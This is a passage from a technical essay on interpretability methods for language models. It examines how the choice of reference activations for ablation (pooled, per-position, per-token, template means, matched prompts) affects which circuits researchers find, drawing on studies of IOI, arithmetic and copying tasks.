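The model needs these numbers but doesn't use their variation between texts. As in the earlier example about genes and legs, they are potential difference makers that make almost no actual difference. The harmless mean in the table was taken over the same places in 100 other texts, which were first tokens (and, in LLaMA2-7B, first full stops or line breaks), not over all tokens.

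A pooled mean would have been quite different. Ruscio and colleagues measured the length of the residual-stream vector at the first token of Llama-3.2-3B as about 593 in the middle layers, roughly 14 times the typical length of about 42 at later positions. In a pooled mean over texts of 15 tokens, the first token has a weight of 1/15 and contributes a vector of length 40. The later vectors partly cancel one another in the average, so the first token may dominate the mean. In texts of 256 tokens, its contribution has a length of only 2.3.

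Pooling over short texts can therefore do harm in two ways. At later positions, it inserts part of a vector that belongs only at the first token. At the first token, it shrinks the massive activations to about a fifteenth of their size, which is close to the zero ablation that ruined both LLaMA2 models.

These figures are for the entire residual stream and apply less directly to ablating a single component, because most components don't write the massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel* traces them to one MLP layer, which produces them when a single number in its input passes a threshold. A pooled mean of that layer's output would have the same problem as a pooled mean of the stream.

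Per-position means avoid this, but they can make the first position untestable. The first token can attend only to itself, so everything the model computes there depends only on which token it is. Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text. Ruscio and colleagues found that, with this token, the first position's stream did not vary across eight prompts at any layer they measured. The per-position mean then equals the original activation, so ablating there has no effect, and no component can appear necessary at that position.

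A researcher also has to treat the BOS token the same way in the reference and evaluation sets. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) finds that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the input includes a BOS token. An average over texts without one would therefore leave out the massive activations that these models have in normal use.

Being the first token after BOS can also affect a token's activations. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), several features that responded to "I" at the start of a sentence responded to the "1" instead when the experimenters put "1." in front. These features depended on which token came first, although they had appeared to respond to the pronoun.

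Sometimes the sink follows a token instead of a position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 8, counting from 0, a strong sink appeared there in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. An average over "position 8" and an average over "BOS tokens" would then differ greatly, although the two classes overlap.

Ruscio and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the first position of Llama-3.2-3B with the mean of later positions in the same prompt. They let tokens attend in both directions to isolate the influence of position carried by the stream. Replacing the stream at one layer reduced that influence by 22%, but replacing it at every layer raised it by 28%. They attribute the rise to the replacement, which varied between prompts while the original stayed the same. A mean from the wrong positions can therefore add variation as well as remove it.

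### A compiled model that counts

Position can also determine which connections belong to a circuit. An example is X-Proportion, one of the tiny models compiled with Tracr that Miller and colleagues used to test circuit-finding algorithms. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

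The model has two layers but uses only the first MLP layer and the second layer's attention head. The MLP layer marks which characters are "x", and the head averages the marks over the current position and all earlier ones. The head needs the positional encoding to distinguish earlier positions from later ones, and this encoding reaches it directly from the input. The edge from the input to the head also carries the characters, but the head doesn't use them.

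Zero ablation of this edge removes the positional encoding. If the head then weighted all five positions equally, it would output 0.4 everywhere. Resampling from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x, changes the characters on the edge but not the positions. The third token still receives the encoding for position 3, so the output stays correct.

One fully known program therefore has two correct circuits, one under zero ablation that includes the edge and one under resample ablation that leaves it out. The algorithms could not recover the zero-ablation circuit because they used resampling. Resampling this edge has no effect, and neither does resampling an edge that the program never uses, so no importance threshold could have made the algorithms include the first and exclude the second.

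Recovery was perfect only after Miller and colleagues had also used resampling to define the correct circuit. They conclude that the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

Resampling preserves the encoding only because the replacement comes from the same position. If the third token received its replacement from the fifth token of another input, the head would get the wrong position and the output could be wrong. A pooled mean would give every token the same blend of encodings, which carries no information about token order. With either reference class, the edge would belong to the circuit again. The second "true" circuit is therefore specific to same-position resampling.

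### The average for a token

Another way to narrow the class is to keep the token and ignore its position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studies averages over all occurrences of a token in a corpus. For the word "October", such an average keeps what the model usually computes at that word and removes what depends on the particular text.

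Researchers approximated each attention head's usual output for a token from two averages: how strongly the token attends to every other kind of token, and what the head copies from each. Early in the training of three Pythia models, they could replace every head with this approximation without worsening the model's predictions. The approximation began to fail at about the time the models learned to continue repeated patterns from earlier in a text.

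Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of trained models by how far their outputs depart from this approximation, and some of the heads near the top track position. This is expected because an average over every occurrence of a token mixes all of its positions.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, use a narrower class that fixes the task, the position and the token together. Their method, context-aware mean ablation, overwrites the entire residual stream at a position instead of one component's output. They wanted to know how long Llama-3-8B can do without exchanging information between the numbers in a sum such as 42 + 20 + 15. For the token "20", the method works as follows:

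1. Run the model on many sums that have 20 as the second number and random first and third numbers.
2. In each run, record the residual stream at the 20 after the first $L$ layers.
3. Average these vectors.
4. In the run on 42 + 20 + 15, overwrite the stream at the 20 after layer $L$ with this average. Do the same at every other token with its own average, then let the remaining layers run.

If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $m(x', t, L)$ is the stream at that position after $L$ layers on prompt $x'$, the replacement is

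$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\left[m(x', t, L)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts, and the condition after the bar restricts it to prompts with the same token at position $t$. The average at the 20 keeps the information that the token is 20, that it is the second number and that the prompt is a sum of three numbers, but nothing about the 42. The 15 doesn't affect the activation there because tokens can't attend to later ones. At the first number, the replacement equals the original because only fixed text comes before it. At the equals sign, all three numbers vary across prompts, so the average has no information about their specific values.

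### Half the layers without exchanging numbers

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and answers 99.4% of these sums correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues defined faithfulness as the share of those correct answers that stayed correct after the ablation, so it depends on answers rather than logit differences. Faithfulness stayed high when the averages replaced up to 15 layers of computation and collapsed at 16.

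They then restricted attention in the later layers. The last token could attend to all the others in the 16th and 17th layers, but only to itself and the BOS token in the remaining 15 layers. In all of these layers, every other token could attend only to itself and the BOS token. This reduced model still gave 99.5% of the original correct answers. They kept the BOS token available to all tokens because removing attention to it severely reduced performance, which fits the findings about attention sinks.

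Tokens may still exchange information in the first 15 layers, because the averages come from complete runs, in which every token attended to the earlier ones. Averaging removes only what varies between sums, and the plus signs never vary. If the reference set had mixed additions and subtractions, the average at a number would have carried less information about which operation to perform. The model might then have stopped working after fewer layers of averaging.

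The method also works better on some models and prompts than on others. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, the averages could replace only about 11 layers before performance fell badly. The best reduced models kept 62% and 65% of correct answers on sums of two numbers. In Llama-3-8B, the same reduced design kept every correct answer when the prompt asked for "the sum of" two numbers in words, but it kept only 0.5% on a word problem about cookies and 0.1% on a short Python program.

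Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that understanding such prompts requires additional components. But if the averages came from the same word problem with different numbers, they would have preserved the early processing of its fixed words. The missing part would then be either an earlier exchange of the numbers or something the restrictions on later attention removed.

### Averages over random tokens

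To find out whether the arithmetic setting mattered, Mamidanna and colleagues replaced the averages with four alternatives in the same reduced model.

| Replacement after the waiting layers | What it keeps | Faithfulness on A + B + C |
|---|---|---|
| Average over sums with the same token at the same position | Token, position and task | 0.995 |
| Average over random text with the same token at the same position | Token and position | 0 |
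| The token's starting vector, copied forward | Token only | 0 |
| Stream computed while each token attends only to itself and BOS | Token and its place in the prompt | 0 |
| Stream from a separate run on BOS and the token alone | Token only | 0 |

The random-text average is taken over texts that keep the prompt's length and the token in question, with every other token drawn from the entire vocabulary with equal probability. Both averages fix the same position and token, yet the model gave nearly all of its correct answers with one and none with the other.

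The comparison can't show what was missing, because several properties of the reference set changed at once. The random texts had no plus signs or equals sign to indicate that the prompt was a sum, and few of their tokens were numbers. They were also gibberish, unlike almost anything in the training data, with far more rare tokens than normal text. Mamidanna and colleagues blame both the unfamiliar input and the loss of arithmetic meaning.

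The other alternatives make the second explanation more likely. In the last two rows of the table, the model received no random tokens and still failed, so they aren't needed to explain a score of zero. But a token that attends only to itself and BOS is also an unusual input, so these tests don't rule out the first explanation.

Another of their results points to the missing context. Performance fell when they stopped using the averages at or before layer 6 and let most tokens attend only to themselves from then on. The early layers seem to give these tokens information about the type of problem, and the averages over sums contain that information.

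Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one property at a time. They could average over ordinary text that has 20 at the right position, which would remove the arithmetic but keep natural language. They could also keep the numbers and vary only the operators. Repeating these tests with fewer layers of averaging would help, because an alternative that fails completely after 15 layers might work after five, and alternatives that all score zero can't be told apart.

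The method also needs each number to be a single token. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, so a number's length changes the position of everything after it.

### Prompts of unequal length

The same difficulty arises in ordinary sentences. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the third word is "lasted", but in "The Black Plague lasted" it is "Plague". A mean over third words would mix a verb with part of a subject. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging within each sentence template. For more varied prompts, the mean has to be taken over words with the same role in the sentence, rather than the same position.

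*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this when searching for circuits. The method starts from edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing what one component passes to another. The estimate multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the score, as in the earlier linear case. Researchers usually add up these estimates over all positions before choosing the most important edges.

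Adding up an edge's effects across positions can hide important edges. An edge with an effect of 100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of 5. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the list of the top 1% of edges changed by 17.1% depending on whether effects at different positions could cancel. Lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%.

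Haklay and colleagues instead score every edge separately at each position, including edges that carry information between positions. On the greater-than task, this gave circuits that were about as faithful as those that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction follows from how the circuits are defined, because a circuit that ignores position must include each of its edges at every position.

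Tests of published circuits are also sensitive to position. When Miller and colleagues kept the docstring circuit only at the positions its discoverers specified, it scored low. They infer that the circuit does significant computation at other positions. The IOI circuit, by contrast, scored higher when they distinguished between positions, and its median faithfulness was well over 100% under edge ablation.

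To combine results from prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and call the set of spans a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span "Subject", even though the second has more words. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and averages the totals over prompts. A language model can write the schema and apply it to the prompts. It did this better when Haklay and colleagues also marked the tokens that most influenced the model under study.

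They use these spans to combine importance scores, but the same labels could define a reference class for activations. A replacement for "war" would then come from the subjects of other sentences, whatever their positions. If a subject had several words, such as "Black Plague", the researcher would still have to decide whether those words should share an average.

Haklay and colleagues report that there is no single correct schema, and their greater-than results show that the choice can matter. A hand-designed schema split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, which suits a task where the answer depends on the last two. A language model that wasn't told which tokens were influential put all four digits into one span. Circuits found with that schema were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, automatically written schemas did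 slightly better than a human one designed for GPT-2 small, so the most useful division into roles may depend on the model as well as the sentence. All prompts must also have the same roles in the same order, which excludes pairs such as "The war lasted from 1453" and "From 1453, the war lasted".

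## Same template and matched prompts

A reference class can hold a whole sentence template constant, rather than only a token or position. The narrowest version in common use pairs each prompt with one other prompt, the same sentence with a few words changed.

### Averages within one template

Wang and colleagues averaged activations within each template of the indirect object identification (IOI) task because the same position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another. Replacing an activation with its template's mean keeps the grammatical information at that position and removes only what varies between sentences in the template.

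One-token fillers keep the words aligned within a template. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, uses them too. The result of a sum might still be the 13th token in one template and the 16th in another, so the researchers gave such tokens shared labels to compare circuits across templates.

Shared labels also allow a reference class of intermediate width. Haklay and colleagues point out that all the IOI templates have five single-token roles in common: the indirect object, the first mention of the repeated name, the token after it, the second mention and the last token. A mean over second mentions from all 15 templates would cover many more sentences than a mean within one template and still match the role. But the surrounding words would vary, so the ablation would also remove any information the component carries about them.

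### How many sentences each average needs

Narrow classes need more data. Suppose a researcher has $N$ reference sentences, divided equally among $k$ templates. Let $W$ be the variance of an activation within a template and $B$ the variance between the templates' means. The variance of an estimated mean is the within-class variance divided by the number of sentences, so a mean within one template has a sampling error of $W/(N/k) = kW/N$. For a new sentence, the expected squared distance between the original activation and its replacement is

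$$W + B + \frac{W}{N}$$

with one mean over all templates, and

$$W + \frac{kW}{N}$$

with a separate mean for each. The separate means are closer only if $B$ is larger than $W(k-1)/N$. With 15 templates and 100 sentences, the variance between templates has to exceed 14% of the variance within them. With 30 sentences, it has to exceed 47%. Reichenbach's two requirements, a narrow class and reliable statistics, conflict here in the same way.

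According to Miller and colleagues, the original IOI test used around seven sentences per template. The standard error of a mean over seven sentences is 38% of the standard deviation of a single activation. They suspect that this noise favours particular wrong names, which would explain why the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose as they averaged over more sentences.

That explanation needs the model to be nonlinear. In a linear model, random names would favour the correct answer as often as the wrong one, so the number of sentences wouldn't matter on average. If the score is curved, the gap between the score with a mean over $n$ sentences and the score with an exact mean shrinks roughly as $1/n$. A mean over one sentence is the same as resample ablation, which gave the IOI circuit a lower faithfulness than mean ablation did. Faithfulness should therefore rise with $n$, as it did. An easy check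 would be to plot faithfulness against $1/n$. The points should lie close to a straight line once $n$ is fairly large.

Small samples also affect which parts of a model a search selects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeats an automatic circuit search on prompts redrawn at random from the original sample, which imitates the effect of limited data. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the edges that appeared in either.

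Some of this instability comes from the search method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared two ways of scoring edges. Both move the input from a partner prompt to the original in small steps and measure the slope of the model's score at each step. The older method multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation. The new method multiplies each slope by the change during that step. Its circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as the older method's, and often more.

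### Name order and wording

Each IOI template comes in two versions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct answer, Mary, is the first name, so the order of the names including the answer is ABBA. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the order is BABA. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was systematically more faithful on BABA prompts.

IOI prompts on the same template are not a homogeneous class in Salmon's sense, because name order divides them into groups with different average faithfulness. Narrowing the reference set can't fix this. Wang and colleagues took their means from sentences with three different names, and ABBA and BABA differ only when a name repeats, so both kinds of prompt get the same replacement. Separate means over ordinary ABBA and BABA prompts would differ, but they would keep the signal that the ablation has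 to remove. It is better to keep the reference set and report faithfulness separately for each order.

Later work suggests that GPT-2 small processes the two orders differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. For every attention head involved, the method removes the contributions of earlier components until the head no longer attends to a given token. It needs no reference set, though removing a contribution amounts to setting it to zero.

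The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by the 15 wordings. One of the main name-copying heads received very different signals in the two orders. In BABA prompts, several earlier heads marked the correct name as the second item in a pair. This can't work in ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first. In those prompts, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive.

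In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits clustered by wording instead. So the properties that make a class inhomogeneous can depend on the model, even when the prompts are the same.

Wu and colleagues found that circuits differed between templates in both models, on IOI, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The IOI result in GPT-2 small is hard to reconcile with the finding that only name order matters there, unless their templates also differed in name order. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways.

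### What a matched prompt reveals

Wang and colleagues used matched prompts to find the parts of their circuit and template means to test the finished circuit. For each IOI prompt, they put three random names into the same sentence and took the replacement activations from that version. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" might be paired with "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to".

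Matched prompts are now standard in comparisons of circuit-finding methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the MIB benchmark, which assigns a fixed partner to every input so that all entrants face the same test.

Li and Janson distinguish total ablation from partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, so it carries no information about it. Zeros, a single mean for the whole task and a random draw from all task prompts meet this condition. A matched prompt gives only partial ablation, because its activation depends on the prompt under test and may carry information that helps the model.

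By this definition, a template mean is also partial, because the researcher chooses which mean to insert by looking at the prompt's template. We can compare how much each replacement could reveal by counting the prompts that might receive it. Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100. The counts below assume 20 possible places and 20 possible objects.

| Replacement | IOI prompts that could receive it |
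|---|---|
| One mean over all templates | About 103 million |
| Mean over one template with a place and an object | About 8 million |
| Same sentence with three new names | About 20,000 |
| Same sentence with two new names in the original order | About 10,000 |
| The prompt itself | 1 |

A single activation may not encode everything these prompts have in common, so the counts only set an upper limit on what it could reveal. If a component carries the word "drink" to the end of the sentence, a partner prompt that also contains "drink" supplies the same information, so the component appears unnecessary.

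A matched prompt reduces the spoofing that comes from contradictory signals. An activation usually contains information about nearby words as well as the word at its own position, so activations from a sentence about a long argument conflict with the context of a sentence about finding a bone. Matched prompts share nearly all their words, which leaves less room for conflict. Li and Janson think this reduction in spoofing is the main reason the method is popular.

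They support this by comparing two tasks. Resample ablation did relatively little damage on the greater-than task, which has only one template, and much more on IOI, where the replacement could come from a different template. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence on its own. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's comparison of free and matched pairs is stronger evidence because it varied the pairing within each task.

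Li and Janson also used KL divergence to measure how much damage matched prompts do to single components on IOI. Their benchmark was the constant replacement that does the least damage.

| Replacement | Average damage | Damage from the best constant as a share of this (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 89% |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.0412 | 32% |
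| Random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 18% |

For the median component, an activation from a matched prompt does hardly more damage than the best constant. On average it does more than eight times as much, so a minority of components, probably including name-copying heads, must account for most of the gap. A matched prompt keeps the rest of the sentence coherent, but it can make such a head promote a wrong name that doesn't appear in the original prompt, whereas a good constant would promote no particular name.

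### How the partner determines the result

A prompt has many possible partners, and each change of wording tests for different information. Wang and colleagues showed this with the four inhibition heads, which stop the name-copying heads from attending to the repeated name. The inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with activations from partners that changed one signal or both. The examples in the table are partners for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

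| Partner begins | Giver in the partner | Repeated name | Position of its first mention | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | John | Same | Same | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Paul | Paul | Random | Same | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary | Mary | Swapped | Same | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary | John | Same | Swapped | −0.99 |
| When Anna and Paul | Anna | Random | Swapped | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John | Mary | Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

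By the necessity score, which is the fraction of the logit difference lost, these heads score 0.31 with the Anna and Paul partner in the second row and 1.89 with the partner in the last row. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits the results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is swapped. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the swapped one. If both signals were absent, the formula would give a logit difference of about zero. Half of the drop in the last row therefore comes from losing the correct signals, and half from inserting the opposite ones.

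The contrast is even clearer for the heads that detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with activations from sentences that had other names in the same positions. The logit difference fell less than 8% as much as when they ablated the inhibition heads. When the replacement sentences changed the positions, it fell at least 88% as much. These heads pass on the position of the earlier mention, so they appear unnecessary with any replacement sentence that preserves it.

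Using partner sentences with longer beginnings, but the same distance between the two mentions, changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. Absolute position therefore doesn't affect what the inhibition heads contribute, although the usual reference sets for this task hold it constant.

The same choice arises in multiple-choice questions, where a model has to work out which answer is right and which letter stands for it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of partner prompt, one that changes the correct letter and one that changes the correct content. A component that tracks only the content should matter only with the second kind.

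### Tasks without a suitable partner

IOI and the greater-than task suit this method because changing one to three words removes the relevant information without moving anything else. In the greater-than task, the partner changes the starting year to one that ends in 01, so that almost any later ending is valid. Li and Janson give examples where no such change seems possible:

- Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position, so "city" would receive the activation for "a".
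- Reversing two directions, such as turning left and walking forward one block, changes the token at many positions.
- Misspelling a word can divide it into several tokens, and the two versions no longer have the same length.

Labels for grammatical roles could help with the first example by matching "city" to "city" wherever it occurs. They help less when the two versions have no words in common at the relevant point. Matching is harder still for ordinary text. To find which components a model uses for grammar in general, a researcher would need a partner prompt for every kind of sentence, and would have to decide each time what counts as grammar and what should stay the same. Li and Janson use this difficulty to argue for their own method, which needs no partners, but matched prompts have the difficulty whatever the alternative.

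### The limit of a perfect match

As a partner becomes more like the prompt, fewer components appear necessary, and a partner that differs in nothing makes none of them necessary.

Scores that divide by the difference between the prompt and its partner become unstable before that point. Wu and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(x) - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')},$$

where $M(x)$ and $M(x')$ are the full model's scores on the prompt and the partner, and $M_{\text{circuit}}(x)$ is the circuit's score on the prompt. With identical prompts this is zero divided by zero. When the model responds to the two prompts in nearly the same way, a small error by the circuit can produce an enormous ratio. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal score of 1 by only 0.27, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Across prompts, the worst scores usually came with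 small denominators, whereas the undivided error tended to be smaller there.

A class of one can also arise by accident. Li and Janson noticed that only the longest IOI prompt in a dataset has a token at the last position, so the mean for that position is that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Taken literally, it would select the prompt itself, because a single run gives the activation for that class of one without sampling error. Wang and colleagues' matched prompts avoid this only because they use different names, a choice based on what the task requires rather than on how reliable the statistics are.

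## Whether different results mean different mechanisms

Changing the prompts or the replacements in an ablation experiment often changes which components and edges are in the circuit. If only the replacements change, the normal run on each prompt is the same in both experiments, so the difference between the circuits must come from the test. If the prompts change too, the model may compute its answers differently on the two sets of prompts, or it may compute them the same way on both while the search returns different circuits.

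### How one computation can give two circuits

Suppose a model passes the same information along two edges, A and B, and either is enough on its own. A search ablates edges one at a time and discards those that make no difference. If it starts with A, ablating A has no effect, so the search discards it. Ablating B now destroys the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. The two circuits have no edge in common, although the model is the same. In a real model, many edges have effects close to the threshold for discarding them, and a slight change in the prompts can change which of them the search keeps.

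Comparing lists of edges therefore can't separate the two explanations, but other tests can help. A researcher can repeat the search on fresh samples of the same kind of prompt. If the resulting circuits differ from one another about as much as circuits for different kinds of prompt do, the kind of prompt has little to do with the difference. The researcher can also run each circuit on the other kind of prompt, where it should fail if the model needs a different mechanism there. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a large circuit may contain both mechanisms. The researcher also needs a positive control, a model known to use two mechanisms, to check that these tests can detect a difference.

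### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) runs all of these tests on a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should predict the target.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. Each band had 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), they took three samples of words in each of the five conditions and extracted a circuit from each sample, which gave 75 circuits.

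The search resampled activations from matched prompts, in which random words from the same band replaced the five repeated words. Switching bands therefore changed both the evaluation set and the reference set.

The circuits differed between bands, and in the four larger models those for rarer words had more edges. But the band accounted for little of the variation. In the 1.4B model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of the edges that appeared in either, and two circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. Across the five models, this gap was statistically reliable but only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

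The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. On average, their accuracy was only two or three percentage points higher on their own band than on the others. Transfer was better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits for the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Their second task, subject-verb agreement, supports this explanation, because circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

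Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M. Edges that appeared in all five did much worse, scoring 12% in the 1.4B model compared with 88% for the full circuits. The example of edges A and B shows how this can happen. If some circuits keep A and the others keep B, neither edge appears in all five, but one of them must appear in at least three, so the set of edges shared by a majority of circuits still works.

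Makou and colleagues also report that adding band-specific edges to the all-five core helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the edges' own band. These edges probably include some that several bands share. In all five models, the gain on a circuit's own band matches the gap between the core and the full circuit to within about 0.001, so the researchers seem to have added back everything outside the core. If so, the result is further evidence that whole circuits transfer, but not that edges unique to one band do. Edges found in a single condition seem to be mostly noise, since only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three samples.

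### The advantage on a circuit's own band

The remaining two or three points could still reflect slight specialisation. To check, Makou and colleagues tested the same circuits on the same prompts with other replacement activations. For mean ablation, they averaged activations at each position over the matched prompts. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the edges outside the all-five core raised accuracy on a circuit's own band than on the other bands.

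| Model | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling ($p$ at most 0.028) and in none under mean ablation ($p$ between 0.0938 and 0.211). The researchers conclude that the advantage is probably a product of resampling rather than a real specialisation.

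The mean-ablation figures do not support this conclusion well. In the three largest models, the own-band advantage was two to four times as large with mean ablation as with resampling. The mean-ablation advantage missed significance because the data were too variable or too few. When a further test added a band of very rare words, mean ablation gave an own-band advantage in all three samples for every model. The $p$-value was 0.041 in both the smallest and the largest model, though the researchers call these values exploratory.

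Zero ablation provides little evidence in the three largest models, where accuracy fell below 0.4% and any advantage would have been tiny. The best evidence for the researchers' view is Pythia-160M, whose circuits still partly worked under zero ablation and showed no advantage.

Makou and colleagues warn that, on the agreement task, a result that is significant under one ablation but not another doesn't show that the two ablations disagree. When they compared the ablations directly on that task, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The same caution applies to the copying task.

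The accuracy of the all-five core also depended heavily on the replacement. In models with 410M parameters or more, it was between 12% and 51% with resampling but at most 0.5% with mean ablation. The all-five core is stricter than the majority core, which recovered 99% of performance under resampling.

A likely reason for the collapse is that resampling leaves much of the computation intact. A matched prompt has the same first 16 words as the original, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the replacement at each of those positions equals the original activation. Copying relies on information computed there, such as which word came just before the target. Resampling preserves that information, so the search can discard edges that carry it. A mean over many prompts removes it, so a circuit without those edges fails. The full circuits also did worse with means, scoring 14% to 68% on their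 own bands compared with 42% to 96% under resampling.

### A control with two known mechanisms

For their positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the last token and copies whatever followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table of token pairs memorised in training.

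Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and ablating the MLP layers there impaired only the memorised rule. The researchers therefore knew before extracting any circuits that the two rules relied on different components.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, compared with about 14% expected by chance for circuits of their sizes. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −0.06, where 1 is complete transfer.

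In the control, one rule relied on attention and the other on MLP layers, so the control shows only that the procedure can detect a large difference. Two ways of copying a word would probably have much more in common. The researchers acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

The researchers also note that the transfer test could reliably detect only an own-band advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The search keeps or discards each edge at all positions together, so two bands that used an edge at different positions would appear to use it in the same way. The search would also miss differences between features inside a component. The results cover one model family and two tasks, and the researchers ran only the main tests on the second task.

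They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the models above 70M, the output then switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when the two prompts came from the same band. The models therefore seem to represent the answer in the same format for rare and common words. This is weaker evidence about how they find the answer, because the swaps worked best in late layers, including the last layer in three of the five models.

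The model's prediction settled later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). Makou and colleagues treat this as a difference in timing within a single mechanism, but someone with a narrower definition of a mechanism could count two.

### Variation between samples of prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports an average overlap of 56% for redrawn samples across three models and three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than). The overlap was 79% for new datasets from the same generators, which the study treats as a distribution shift, and 80% for paraphrased prompts.

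It seems odd that new wording changes a circuit less than redrawing the same prompts. One reason may be that random redrawing leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so each sample is less varied. The averages also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

The 56% reflects sampling variation, since there is no reason to think a model changes its mechanism when a prompt appears twice in the data. A difference between the circuits for two kinds of prompt needs another explanation only if it is larger than this variation.

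Some of the variation comes from the effects of single edges, which differ across prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, researchers measured each edge's effect exactly and found a standard deviation across prompts of about half the mean. An average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean. With a fast approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the standard error would often exceed 10%, which is enough to change the order of edges with similar effects.

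Many of the resulting circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. They gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs with redrawn samples, 30% with new datasets and 15% with paraphrases. If two circuits both fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, the difference between them is not evidence of two mechanisms.

### Families of prompts within one task

Other variation between prompts is systematic. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for single IOI prompts fall into families by name order or by wording. This suggests that a dataset for one task may mix several classes of prompt, in which case its average circuit may not describe any of them well.

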